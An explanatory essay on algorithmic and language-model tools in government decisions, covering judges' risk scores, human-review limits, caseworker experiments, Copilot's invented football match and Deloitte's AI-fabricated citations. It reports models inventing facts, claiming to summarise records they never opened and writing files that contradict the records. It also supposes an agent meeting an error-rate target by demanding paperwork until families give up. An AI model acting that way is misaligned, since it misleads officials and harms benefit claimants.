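In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A score below a cutoff came with a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison, but judges were free to ignore it.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) tested whether risk scores influenced judges by comparing defendants just above and just below the cutoff. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores did influence judges, but judges still incarcerated more than half of the people the tool recommended against incarcerating.

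Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the total amount of incarceration stayed the same. If the scores had helped judges pick out the riskier people, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. The version they published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by 4. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may know the risk and think the defendant less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that earlier studies, including the New York bail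 simulation, overestimated how often judges misjudge risk.

Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities did not measurably change statewide, but they grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

Kentucky had a similar experience after a 2011 law made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which covers more than a million criminal cases, found that releases increased only slightly and that judges gradually went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

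Software's recommendations can affect decisions separately from its predictions. The economist Alex Albright studied a change in Kentucky that altered the recommendations judges received but not the risk predictions, and found that this alone changed their decisions. One possible reason is that a recommendation to release gives judges something to cite if they are blamed for releasing someone dangerous. Judges, like child-welfare hotline workers, get more blame for missing a danger than for overreacting, as many judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac.

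*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the first field trial to assign a risk score at random, which had a sample of 1,891. The score made no detectable difference to the main outcomes. The review also found little evidence that judges rely too heavily on scores, so automation bias may be a smaller problem in courts than many lawyers fear.

### Does a promise of oversight make things worse?

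In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that they share two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the checking that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies still make faulty tools look acceptable, because an agency can answer any complaint by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor can also blame that official if something goes wrong.

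Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process.

The argument about blame is strong and doesn't depend on laboratory results, but the claim that people can't check a tool's output is too sweeping. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All of the four used experts doing work that fitted their jobs, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions found much less of it. Green himself accepts that Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

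Expertise alone doesn't make someone a good checker, though. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) cites a review of 136 comparisons between formulas and human experts. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 46% of them, the experts in less than 6%, and the two were roughly level in 48%.

Recht explains that this long-running contest between human judgment and formulas assumes that both use the same information. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who made the case for formulas in 1954, also gave the classic exception. A formula may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction for this Friday.

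Medicine offers some evidence that such exceptions are common enough to matter. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) looked for patients whose chest X-rays an algorithm could not usefully tell apart, and checked whether doctors could. The algorithms were at least as accurate as the doctors on average, but the doctors' judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the researchers could identify these patients in advance. An official who second-guesses a score by rereading the same file will probably add little, but one who telephones the employer may learn something the file leaves out.

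### What happened when researchers planted wrong answers

The best evidence on language models comes from an experiment reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had decided beforehand which suggestions would be wrong, and the share that were right ranged from 53% to 100%, depending on the group.

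On average, caseworkers got 49% of the questions right without suggestions, 57% with suggestions from the least accurate chatbots and 76% with suggestions from the most accurate.

But the wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. Random guessing would have scored at least 20%. The harm was greatest on the easy questions, which 75% of caseworkers could answer by themselves. A wrong suggestion cut that share by about two-thirds.

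By these numbers, a chatbot has to be much more accurate to help caseworkers on easy questions than on hard ones. On the hard ones, caseworkers scored 22% alone, 68% with a correct suggestion and 13% with a wrong one, so even a chatbot that was right one time in five would have slightly raised their accuracy. On the easy ones, it would have had to be right more than four times in five to avoid lowering their accuracy. The second figure is rough because there were only four easy questions, but if an agency gives its staff a chatbot for everything, new errors on routine cases could easily offset some of the gains on unusual ones.

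Caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate chatbots. They also ignored good advice. Those with a perfect chatbot still got only 65% of hard questions right.

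The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so a caseworker with the policy manual open might catch more errors. On the other hand, participants knew they were taking a test, and more than a third still failed a check of whether they had read the instructions carefully.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on real past claims at Colorado's unemployment agency. Eight adjudicators wrote 788 drafts of follow-up questions for claimants and employers, using the model in some weeks and working without it in others. All eight called the tool useful, but six quality reviewers, who didn't know which drafts had been written with it, found no significant improvement. The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

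The model was small enough to run inside the state's secure system, so a leading model from 2026 might have done better. Reviewers preferred the drafts written by adjudicators working alone to the questions the agency had originally sent in 56% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in only 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually good at the job. They also had no backlog and knew someone would read their work, which may have helped as much as any software.

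### Is a written rationale harder to check than a score?

An official who sees only a score of 17 has no reasoning to check. A language model can write a polished explanation of why a family should lose its benefits, but whether this makes errors easier to spot depends on how the official reads it.

A rationale can help because it contains claims that an official can check. If it mentions wages of $900 in March, the official can compare that figure with the March payslip. Gosciak and colleagues suggest having chatbots quote the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can verify the answer, and the researchers are now testing whether this improves accuracy.

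Checking a model's output against a long file takes work, and people avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who trusted the chatbot more and people who thought they knew the topic were less accurate when its answer was wrong. Green also cites research in which explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm's bad advice.

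Omissions are even harder for reviewers to catch. Moon and colleagues found that language models could trace broad themes through a Canadian child-welfare agency's files but could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. An official who reads a summary of the wrong notes will see nothing wrong with it, and can find the missing notes only by opening the file.

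None of these experiments gave people the same wrong recommendation with and without a rationale, so we don't yet know whether a rationale helps them catch the error. A rationale with exact references is probably better than a bare score when an office has plenty of time, but probably worse when it is busy, because a plausible explanation makes checking the evidence feel less necessary.

### What a reviewer needs

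To catch a tool's errors, reviewers first need information that is independent of the tool. Allegheny's staff had this from the telephone call and the original records, but Michigan's investigators lacked it if they looked only at an unanswered questionnaire.

Of the requirements for human review, time is the easiest to calculate, yet agencies seem most likely to forget it. Suppose a system flags 1,000 cases a day and an official spends five minutes on each. That takes about 83 hours, a full day's work for about 11 people who each spend 7.5 hours on nothing else. Two reviewers working the same hours would have 54 seconds for each case.

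Five minutes is also optimistic. It may be enough to read a summary and click a button, but not to call an employer or wait for a claimant to find a document. At half an hour per case, the agency would need about 67 reviewers. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green making the same point about Gmail's spam protection, that human overseers "have many cases to review". Recht adds that constant checking causes decision fatigue, and that people who rely on a tool gradually lose the expertise they need to check it.

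Reviewers also need the authority to disagree, and disagreeing should not be much harder than agreeing. Virginia's judges had so much authority that the scores achieved little, but most benefits staff have less authority. If an official can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, a tired official will accept more recommendations. Asking for a short reason either way would remove that difference, though it would take more of the reviewers' time.

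Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. If the software makes the right recommendation in 98% of those 1,000 cases, an official who approves everything will also be right 98% of the time. Neither the official nor a manager will notice anything unusual, and the 20 people with wrong decisions may never appeal. Reviewers can't learn which recommendations deserve a second look unless someone rechecks a sample of approved cases and tells them the results.

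### An official calls human review "untenable"

American agencies are now short of the staff needed for human review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

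Rojas would give each agent "minimal privileges" and a minimal role. He would let agents run without a person only where an agency had a good risk-management framework, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. The agency would monitor the agents continuously and follow "zero-trust" principles, which means checking every access request, even those from inside the network. He also called for more regulation of AI.

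Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and favoured keeping humans in the loop. He said that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. Most of the other officials Will quotes talked about governance without taking a position on human review. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health described building a system for applying data and spending policies to AI tools. Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said his agency uses only specific models and monitors them continuously.

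Rojas is right that human review offers no protection when nobody has time to do it, and his controls make sense for security. They could stop an agent from opening files it shouldn't read, but MiDAS did most of its damage while working within its permissions. If an agent misread a payslip it was allowed to open and then recommended the wrong benefit, the controls would not stop it, because the mistake would not look unusual on the network.

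An agency with too few reviewers could instead concentrate them on cases where a mistake would hurt someone. If 100 of the 1,000 flagged cases could end in a family losing money, spending half an hour on each would take 50 hours, or about a day's work for seven people. The agency would still need to recheck some of the other 900, because the software may also be wrong about which cases are harmless.

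## What are governments now using language models and agents for?

Most of the language models that governments used in 2026 answered staff's questions, summarized files or wrote first drafts. That is much less than Rudolf Rojas wanted, which was for agents to do the work and report back. The table orders these uses by how much an agency delegates to the software.

| Step | What the software does | What an official still does |
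|---|---|---|
| Answering | Replies to a question | Decides whether to rely on the answer |
| Summarising | Shortens a file or an interview | Reads the summary, and perhaps the original |
| Drafting | Writes a letter, report or ruling | Edits and signs it |
| Recommending | Proposes a decision or flags a case | Accepts or rejects the proposal |
| Acting | Changes a record, sends a notice or makes a payment | Checks afterwards, if at all |

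### Answering and summarising

A chatbot for the public is on the lowest step, but its answers reach people without an official seeing them first. New York City launched one for business owners in 2023. In 2024, The Markup found that it was telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal.

Many more chatbots serve officials. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, but people are not very good at judging how long a task would otherwise have taken.

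Britain's Home Office has also tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making system* (2025) estimated that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case. However, 9% of them were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the department removed those from the pilot. The time saving would disappear if officials spent an extra 23 minutes per case checking summaries against transcripts.

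Other summaries carry much less risk. South Korea's science ministry has a tool that searches social media and other sources for news about AI, and it shares the analysis with relevant agencies every morning, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). A mistake in that analysis could embarrass someone, but it wouldn't cause a family to lose its benefits.

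### Drafting

The best test of language-model drafting in a benefits office is the Colorado trial described earlier, in which the model saved adjudicators almost no time. In a more ambitious plan, Nevada agreed in 2024 to pay Google about $1.4 million for software that would read transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and draft a ruling for a human referee to review.

Drafting police reports is a more common use. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and many police body cameras, began selling Draft One in 2024. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and turns the transcript into a draft report, which the officer has to edit and sign.

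AI drafting of police reports was sold mainly as a way to reduce the time officers spend typing. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested it in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports at a medium-sized American police department. AI drafting made no significant difference to how long the reports took. A separate comparison using a year of the department's reports had the same result. The trial did not establish whether AI drafting made reports more accurate, and it used an early product that may have performed worse than current ones.

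Accuracy was also hard for outsiders to check. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original drafts. Without them, a defence lawyer can't tell which words came from the officer and which from the software, and a police department can't count how many errors its officers corrected.

In June 2026, police in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). A witness statement is supposed to record what the witness remembers, so a plausible sentence written by AI rather than the officer is a problem even if it is true.

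### Recommending and acting

Michigan's tool for reading food-aid cases belongs on the fourth step because it flags possible errors and leaves the decision to staff. Brazil has introduced AI to help detect fake medical certificates in disability benefit claims. Claimants had used AI to produce some of the fakes (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*).

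Officials can also move up the scale without permission. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported in October that a senior detective in Derbyshire was under investigation for possible gross misconduct after allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. If the allegation is true, a tool for answering questions was recommending what to do about suspects.

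Examples of the last step are still rare, at least for language models. A state pilot in Utah lets AI systems issue or renew certain prescriptions. South Korea's science ministry has only announced a plan to develop agents for repetitive administrative tasks. Schmitz and colleagues found that some countries already let AI handle routine cases on its own, but saw no precedent for using agents more comprehensively.

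Governments gave software this much authority long before they had language models, though, as Michigan did with MiDAS in 2013.

### What the official counts include

The US government's latest public inventory of its civilian agencies' AI lists 3,611 uses in 2025, more than double the 1,757 a year earlier (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Only about half of them (1,818) had reached a pilot or full deployment.

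The growth rate is uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, because it started from a higher total for 2024 (its figures imply about 2,130). Asked whether the rise came from better reporting or new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told the federal technology news site FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA alone listed 425 uses.

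These totals also mix language models with older technology, such as predictive models. In a narrower count, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses as "high-impact", which requires the agencies to report on testing, monitoring and appeals. They left out some of the required information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed. An agency may have done the tests without reporting them, but outsiders can't check.

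The definition of high-impact has also become narrower. In 2024 it covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Now the AI has to be the "principal basis" for one. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. By that test, a summary that leaves out the most important page of a file might not count as high-impact, because the official who read the summary made the decision.

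Contractors were involved in developing 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies described the development. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies to collect lessons from such purchases and apply them to future ones.

An inventory can only include the uses an agency knows about. Two of the best-documented failures so far began with a search by a police employee in Britain and some last-minute formatting by a consultancy in Australia, uses that few agencies would have thought to list.

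### The football match that never happened

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting fans in the stadium. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at events, had decided on 16 October that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets. The group relied mainly on advice from West Midlands Police.

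After government ministers objected, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider. The police gave it a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, investigated, and someone involved told him that the claim came from a Microsoft Copilot search (Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*).

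The invented match therefore can't have caused the original ban, which came eight days before the report. But Copilot may have had an earlier influence. The police had become much more worried about Maccabi's fans because of violence around a match in Amsterdam in November 2024, and on 10 October a commander wrote to the safety group about the violence. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, found that some of the questionable information in that letter came from an AI search.

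Many of the errors were human. The police wrote in their report that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors the number was 1,200. The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police said that a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal.

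Cooke concluded that the force had suffered from confirmation bias. Officers could easily have overlooked a false match that fitted the case they were already making.

Several people could have caught it:

1. The employee who ran the search could have looked at either club's past results, which would have taken a minute or two. The IOPC, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, is investigating an allegation that a staff member got inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.
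2. The force's intelligence staff should have validated the material. Cooke found that some of it never went through them, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.
3. The senior officers who approved the report could have asked how the West Ham match had gone. If Maccabi really had played in London two years earlier, the police there would have been the obvious people to call. Cooke notes that the force spoke only to the Dutch.
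4. The safety group could have asked the same question. The committee criticised it for not challenging the police evidence.

The second check matters most, because it was the force's normal procedure and did not depend on anyone being suspicious.

The force then took nearly three months to give the correct explanation. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told the committee on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, since the use of Copilot appears to have been unauthorised and staff had not initially told him about it. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, who had left the force, and four other people. It has not decided whether any of them has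 a case to answer.

Copilot only answered a question here, which is the first step on the scale. Its answer still ended up in official advice about whether to exclude a whole group of fans, because each person who passed it on treated it as already checked by someone else.

### Invented references in a review of welfare penalties

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, a partly automated system that penalises people on benefits who do not meet obligations such as looking for work. After Robodebt, the department had good reason to check whether its software followed the law, and in December 2024 it hired the consultancy Deloitte to do so for about A$440,000.

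Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed and alerted the media. Fortune (2025) reported that the errors also included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025). The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use a version of ChatGPT to analyse the system's code. But at the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool for two seemingly harmless jobs, shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations.

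A review of an automated welfare system contained errors about Deanna Amato's test case, which had helped to end Robodebt, another automated welfare system.

Both mistakes should have been easy to catch before Deloitte delivered the report. The team had given the software its complete list of sources, so it could have compared the finished citations with that list and found any title that wasn't on it. A lawyer could have checked the summary against the court's documents. Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, its chief executive wrote more bluntly that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)).

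The department learned of the errors from a journalist, but it could have caught them itself by looking up a few references before it published the report.

Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. Its review of the code may well be sound, since that was separate work. But the report relied on some of the citations to support its arguments. In an enquiry published by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the journalist complained that the report cited an article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a point about software design. Carney, the former tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt, was arguing against excessive conditions on benefits.

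Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. The client replied that nobody had told it AI was to blame, and demanded A$97,587.11 back. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, confirmed that Deloitte paid the refund, which was about 22% of the original contract.

The errors came from uses of AI that nobody had asked the department about. A written proposal for the agreed use, on the code, had covered the risks and how to limit them.

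### More claims to process

The public also uses language models to deal with governments. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for this kind of help.

A search for services where AI seemed to be causing a surge in demand found 84 in 11 countries. In Germany, some of the courts that hear benefits disputes saw their caseload rise by 55% in 2025 and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some letters in those cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-written ones.

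Most of this use is fairly simple. In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write persuasive legal text cheaply, and they generally submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues did not yet see agents filling in forms on government websites on their own. That would be harder to notice, since a form completed by an agent can look exactly like one completed by a person.

The evidence that AI caused these surges is suggestive at best. The researchers included a case only if officials or another reputable source had blamed AI, and an overworked office might blame AI for a rise that had other causes. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But the method would miss any surge that nobody had publicly linked to AI.

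Some of the new claims probably challenge official mistakes that people used to put up with. Many of the people whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud never appealed, and more might have if software had explained the notice and drafted a reply. But Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that the German claimants had become more likely to win, and a court has to read even a hopeless claim before dismissing it.

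Either way, somebody has to read the cases. If a court's caseload rises by 55% and its staff stays the same, the time available for each case falls by about 35%. A benefits office in that position would struggle to give reviewers the half-hour they need to check a difficult case.

Governments responded in just over half of the 84 cases. In 14 cases they made it harder to submit something, for example by blocking certain internet addresses. This works quickly, but fees and extra steps tend to put off poorer people and those less comfortable with computers, who may have the most to gain from an AI assistant. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, nearly all limited to one part of the process. British planning authorities, for instance, have used AI to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of public comments, some written with AI.

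## Which of the old faults carry over to language-model agents?

The record of fixed rules and learned scores is only indirect evidence about agents, and few agencies let agents decide cases yet, so much of any comparison is inference. Researchers often overlook such limits. Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of the papers they reviewed on AI in government drew broader conclusions than the systems studied could support.

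The table covers five faults that did much of the damage in the older systems.

| Old fault | In a language-model agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proxy | Weaker when written law settles the answer, as bad as before when the task is a forecast | Mostly inference |
| Low base rate | Unchanged, unless the agent gathers more evidence before flagging anyone | Arithmetic |
| Feedback loop | Probably stronger, because agents write in the files that later models read | Inference |
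| One error repeated in every office | Can spread further, but is quicker to correct once somebody finds it | Inference, with some support from tests |
| Outputs nobody can contest | Better or worse, depending on what the agency discloses | Inference |

### Where an agent could do better

Robodebt spread a year's wages evenly over 26 fortnights. An agent could open a claimant's payslips, find that her job ended halfway through the year and apply the legal test, which was what she earned in each fortnight. If a payslip was missing, it could ask her for it. It could also use facts that the form has no field for. The assessor who reported no foot problems for an amputee could have explained why in one sentence, which a language model could have taken into account.

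Agents are also easier to correct. When Amsterdam reweighted its training data to remove one bias from its fraud score, the opposite bias appeared in the live pilot. An agency can instruct an agent in one sentence never to treat an unanswered letter as a sign of fraud. The model may not follow the instruction every time, but a claimant's lawyer can read it and object to it, which was hardly possible with Rotterdam's 500 decision trees.

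Many of an agent's tasks have answers somebody can check, which may be the biggest difference from the older predictive tools. An expert can use a household's income, its size and the written rules to work out whether it qualifies for food aid this month, whereas nobody can check today whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The expert can also check cases the agency refused, so selective labels are much less of a problem. This advantage disappears when the question needs judgement, such as whether a claimant meant to deceive the agency or whether a child is safe at home.

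An agent also only has to do better than an agency's existing staff. The Los Angeles caseworkers got about half of the difficult food-aid questions right without help, though they would probably do better with the rules in front of them. An agent that can search the whole policy manual for every case could plausibly make fewer mistakes than an official with five minutes per file.

The strongest case for using agents may be to find people whom agencies have wrongly turned away. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications a year and 300 of those refusals are wrong. If staff have time to recheck 500 refusals chosen at random, they will find about 15 of the mistakes. If an agent first rereads all 10,000 and flags 60% of the wrongful refusals and 10% of the correct ones, it will flag 1,150 cases, of which 180 are mistakes. Staff who recheck 500 of the flagged cases will find about 78 mistakes,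 roughly five times as many. False alarms would take some staff time, but no family would lose anything because of them.

### How well do language models read case files?

All of this depends on the model reading the file correctly, which Moon and colleagues tested at the Canadian child-welfare agency. The agency wanted to know why some families' cases stayed open so long. Its caseworkers write a plan for each family, with activities such as learning to control anger, and keep notes on every visit and call.

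The researchers gave the notes and the planned activities to Llama 3.1, a small language model that they could run without sending confidential records to an outside company. The model summarized each note, then answered yes or no to whether the summary indicated progress on an activity. One of the researchers also read all 6,031 notes from the 100 families and consulted agency staff about the ambiguous ones. The table compares the model's answers with that reading. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

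| Length of case | Cohen's kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did worst on the longer cases, which were the ones the agency most wanted to understand. It tended to report progress where there was none.

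A leading model from 2026 would probably avoid some of these errors. The researchers had removed names from the notes, so when a plan required the father to do something, the model accepted notes about anyone doing it. It also failed to connect a hospital's initials and the term "Form 1" with mental-health treatment. Other errors would be harder to fix. One plan asked the agency to find a mediator for two separated parents, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up doing the job. Agency staff could see arguments on both sides about whether that counted as progress on the plan.

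Moon and colleagues gave the model a specific question, but in *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested what agents do with vague instructions. They built four sets of files, for a city's participatory budget, a hospital's staffing plan, a college's course catalogue and a programme for monitoring waterways. Each set contained problems with a checkable solution, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the records. Ten models each worked on every set 15 times under each of four prompts, for 2,400 runs in total. Three prompts, including "Do what you want," let the agent choose what to do. The fourth asked for a short summary of the files.

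When agents were free to choose what to do, they opened the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the prompt asked for a summary, they produced something in 86% of runs but opened the records in only half. So in at least 36% of the runs with the summary prompt, the agent produced something without opening the records it was supposed to summarise.

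The researchers later added a prompt worded more like a busy manager's request: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models named at least one of the planted problems in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a problem in 87% of its runs, but in 35% of them it also wrote a file that contradicted the records, such as one with a wrong budget figure.

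Most of these models were small or more than a year old, and current agents would probably do more of the work. The agents also had no way to ask a question. In about a third of the free runs, they said they needed an instruction, which would be sensible in a real office. The wrong figures are harder to dismiss because they came from the model that did the most work. An agency that replaces an idle agent with a more active one may therefore get more errors along with more output, although one model is too few to establish a pattern.

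### Proxies and base rates still matter

The child-welfare agency wanted to know whether families were becoming safer, but the model measured progress on a written plan. In the longest cases, new problems arose, such as a parent's drug use or arrest, and the plan no longer fitted the family. Even if the model had read every note correctly, it would still have measured progress on an outdated plan.

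Instructions to an agent can also rely on bad proxies. If a state tells an agent to lower its food-aid error rate, the agent could do so by demanding paperwork until families with irregular wages give up, although no study has documented an agent doing this. Arrests also remain a poor measure of crime when a court asks a language model whether a defendant will reoffend, however well the model reads the file.

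Low base rates make any system's positive results less reliable. In most of the Canadian cases, roughly half of the notes were relevant to the plan. At that rate, given the model's error rates for short cases, about 77% of its "yes" answers would be right. If only 5% of notes were relevant, the same error rates would make just 15% right. If 2% of claims were fraudulent, even a far better model that caught 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones would be wrong about 35% of the claims it flagged.

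Asking claimants for evidence could improve accuracy more than a better initial prediction would. The fraud tool in the earlier example flagged 160 fraudulent claims and 980 honest ones. Suppose an agent asked all these claimants for a payslip, and the replies cleared 90% of the honest claims and 5% of the fraudulent ones. Of the 250 claims still under suspicion, 61% would be fraudulent, up from 14%. But the improvement depends on people replying. If 40% of the honest claimants never answered and the agency kept them under suspicion, the figure would be 28%.

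### One model's note becomes another's evidence

In the urn model of policing, patrols changed which crimes the police recorded. An agent can change the record more directly, by writing in it. A false claim could grow like this:

1. A caseworker notes that a neighbour accused a father of hitting his son.
2. A model shortens the file and writes "history of physical abuse".
3. Months later, another model reads both the note and the summary, treats them as separate sources and writes that there have been repeated reports of abuse.
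4. An official short of time reads only the latest summary.

Suppose each time a model rewrites a set of files, it adds a false claim to 2% of the files that had none, and nobody removes any. After ten rewrites, about 18% of the files would contain a false claim. If somebody checked the originals before each rewrite and corrected half of the affected files, the share would level off at around 4%.

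These figures are invented, and nobody has yet measured such a loop in a real agency that uses agents. The closest real example is the nonexistent football match in the West Midlands Police report, although people rather than models passed that claim along. The loop would be weaker if every summary linked to its sources and the next model read the sources instead of the summary. But if an agency doesn't keep track of which words came from software, as with Axon's police reports, it can't easily find the original mistake.

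### The same mistake in every office

MiDAS repeated its errors across one state, but a popular language model could repeat a misreading of the law across many states and in several countries, because agencies buy from the same few suppliers.

Suppose 50 offices each handle 1,000 claims from seasonal workers, and the staff of two offices misread the rule on irregular pay. They get 2,000 claims wrong, and somebody may notice that those two offices decide differently from the other 48. If all 50 use a model that misreads the rule, they get 50,000 claims wrong and no office stands out. A person or a different model would be a better check on these decisions than the same model, which may well repeat the mistake.

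There is some evidence that a model tends to behave similarly in different government offices. Kozachek and Srivastava found that results differed more between models than between prompts or between the four public services. When the models were free to choose what to do, one produced something in 90% of runs and another in none, although they had the same files and instructions.

However, once somebody finds the misreading, a corrected instruction can reach all 50 offices the same day, which would be much faster than retraining their staff. Finding it could take longer than with MiDAS, because a language model may apply a rule correctly in one case and wrongly in another with slightly different wording, whereas a programmer can trace a wrong result in MiDAS to a line of code.

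### Explanations and appeals

Unlike a numerical risk score, a language model can give a reason for any decision. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that this reason may not reflect what produced the output, and that people may believe it because it is well written. They also point out that the agency, the company that built the model and the company that runs it share responsibility, so a person who wants to complain may not know whom to blame.

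Even an explanation of this kind can help a claimant. If the letter states that she earned $900 in March, she can send her March payslip to prove it wrong, regardless of how the model reached its decision. An agency can also log every file the agent opened, a more complete record than most caseworkers leave. If the agent never opened the payslip, that would be a strong ground for appeal. But when she disproves one reason, the model can easily supply another, and the agency may allow this.

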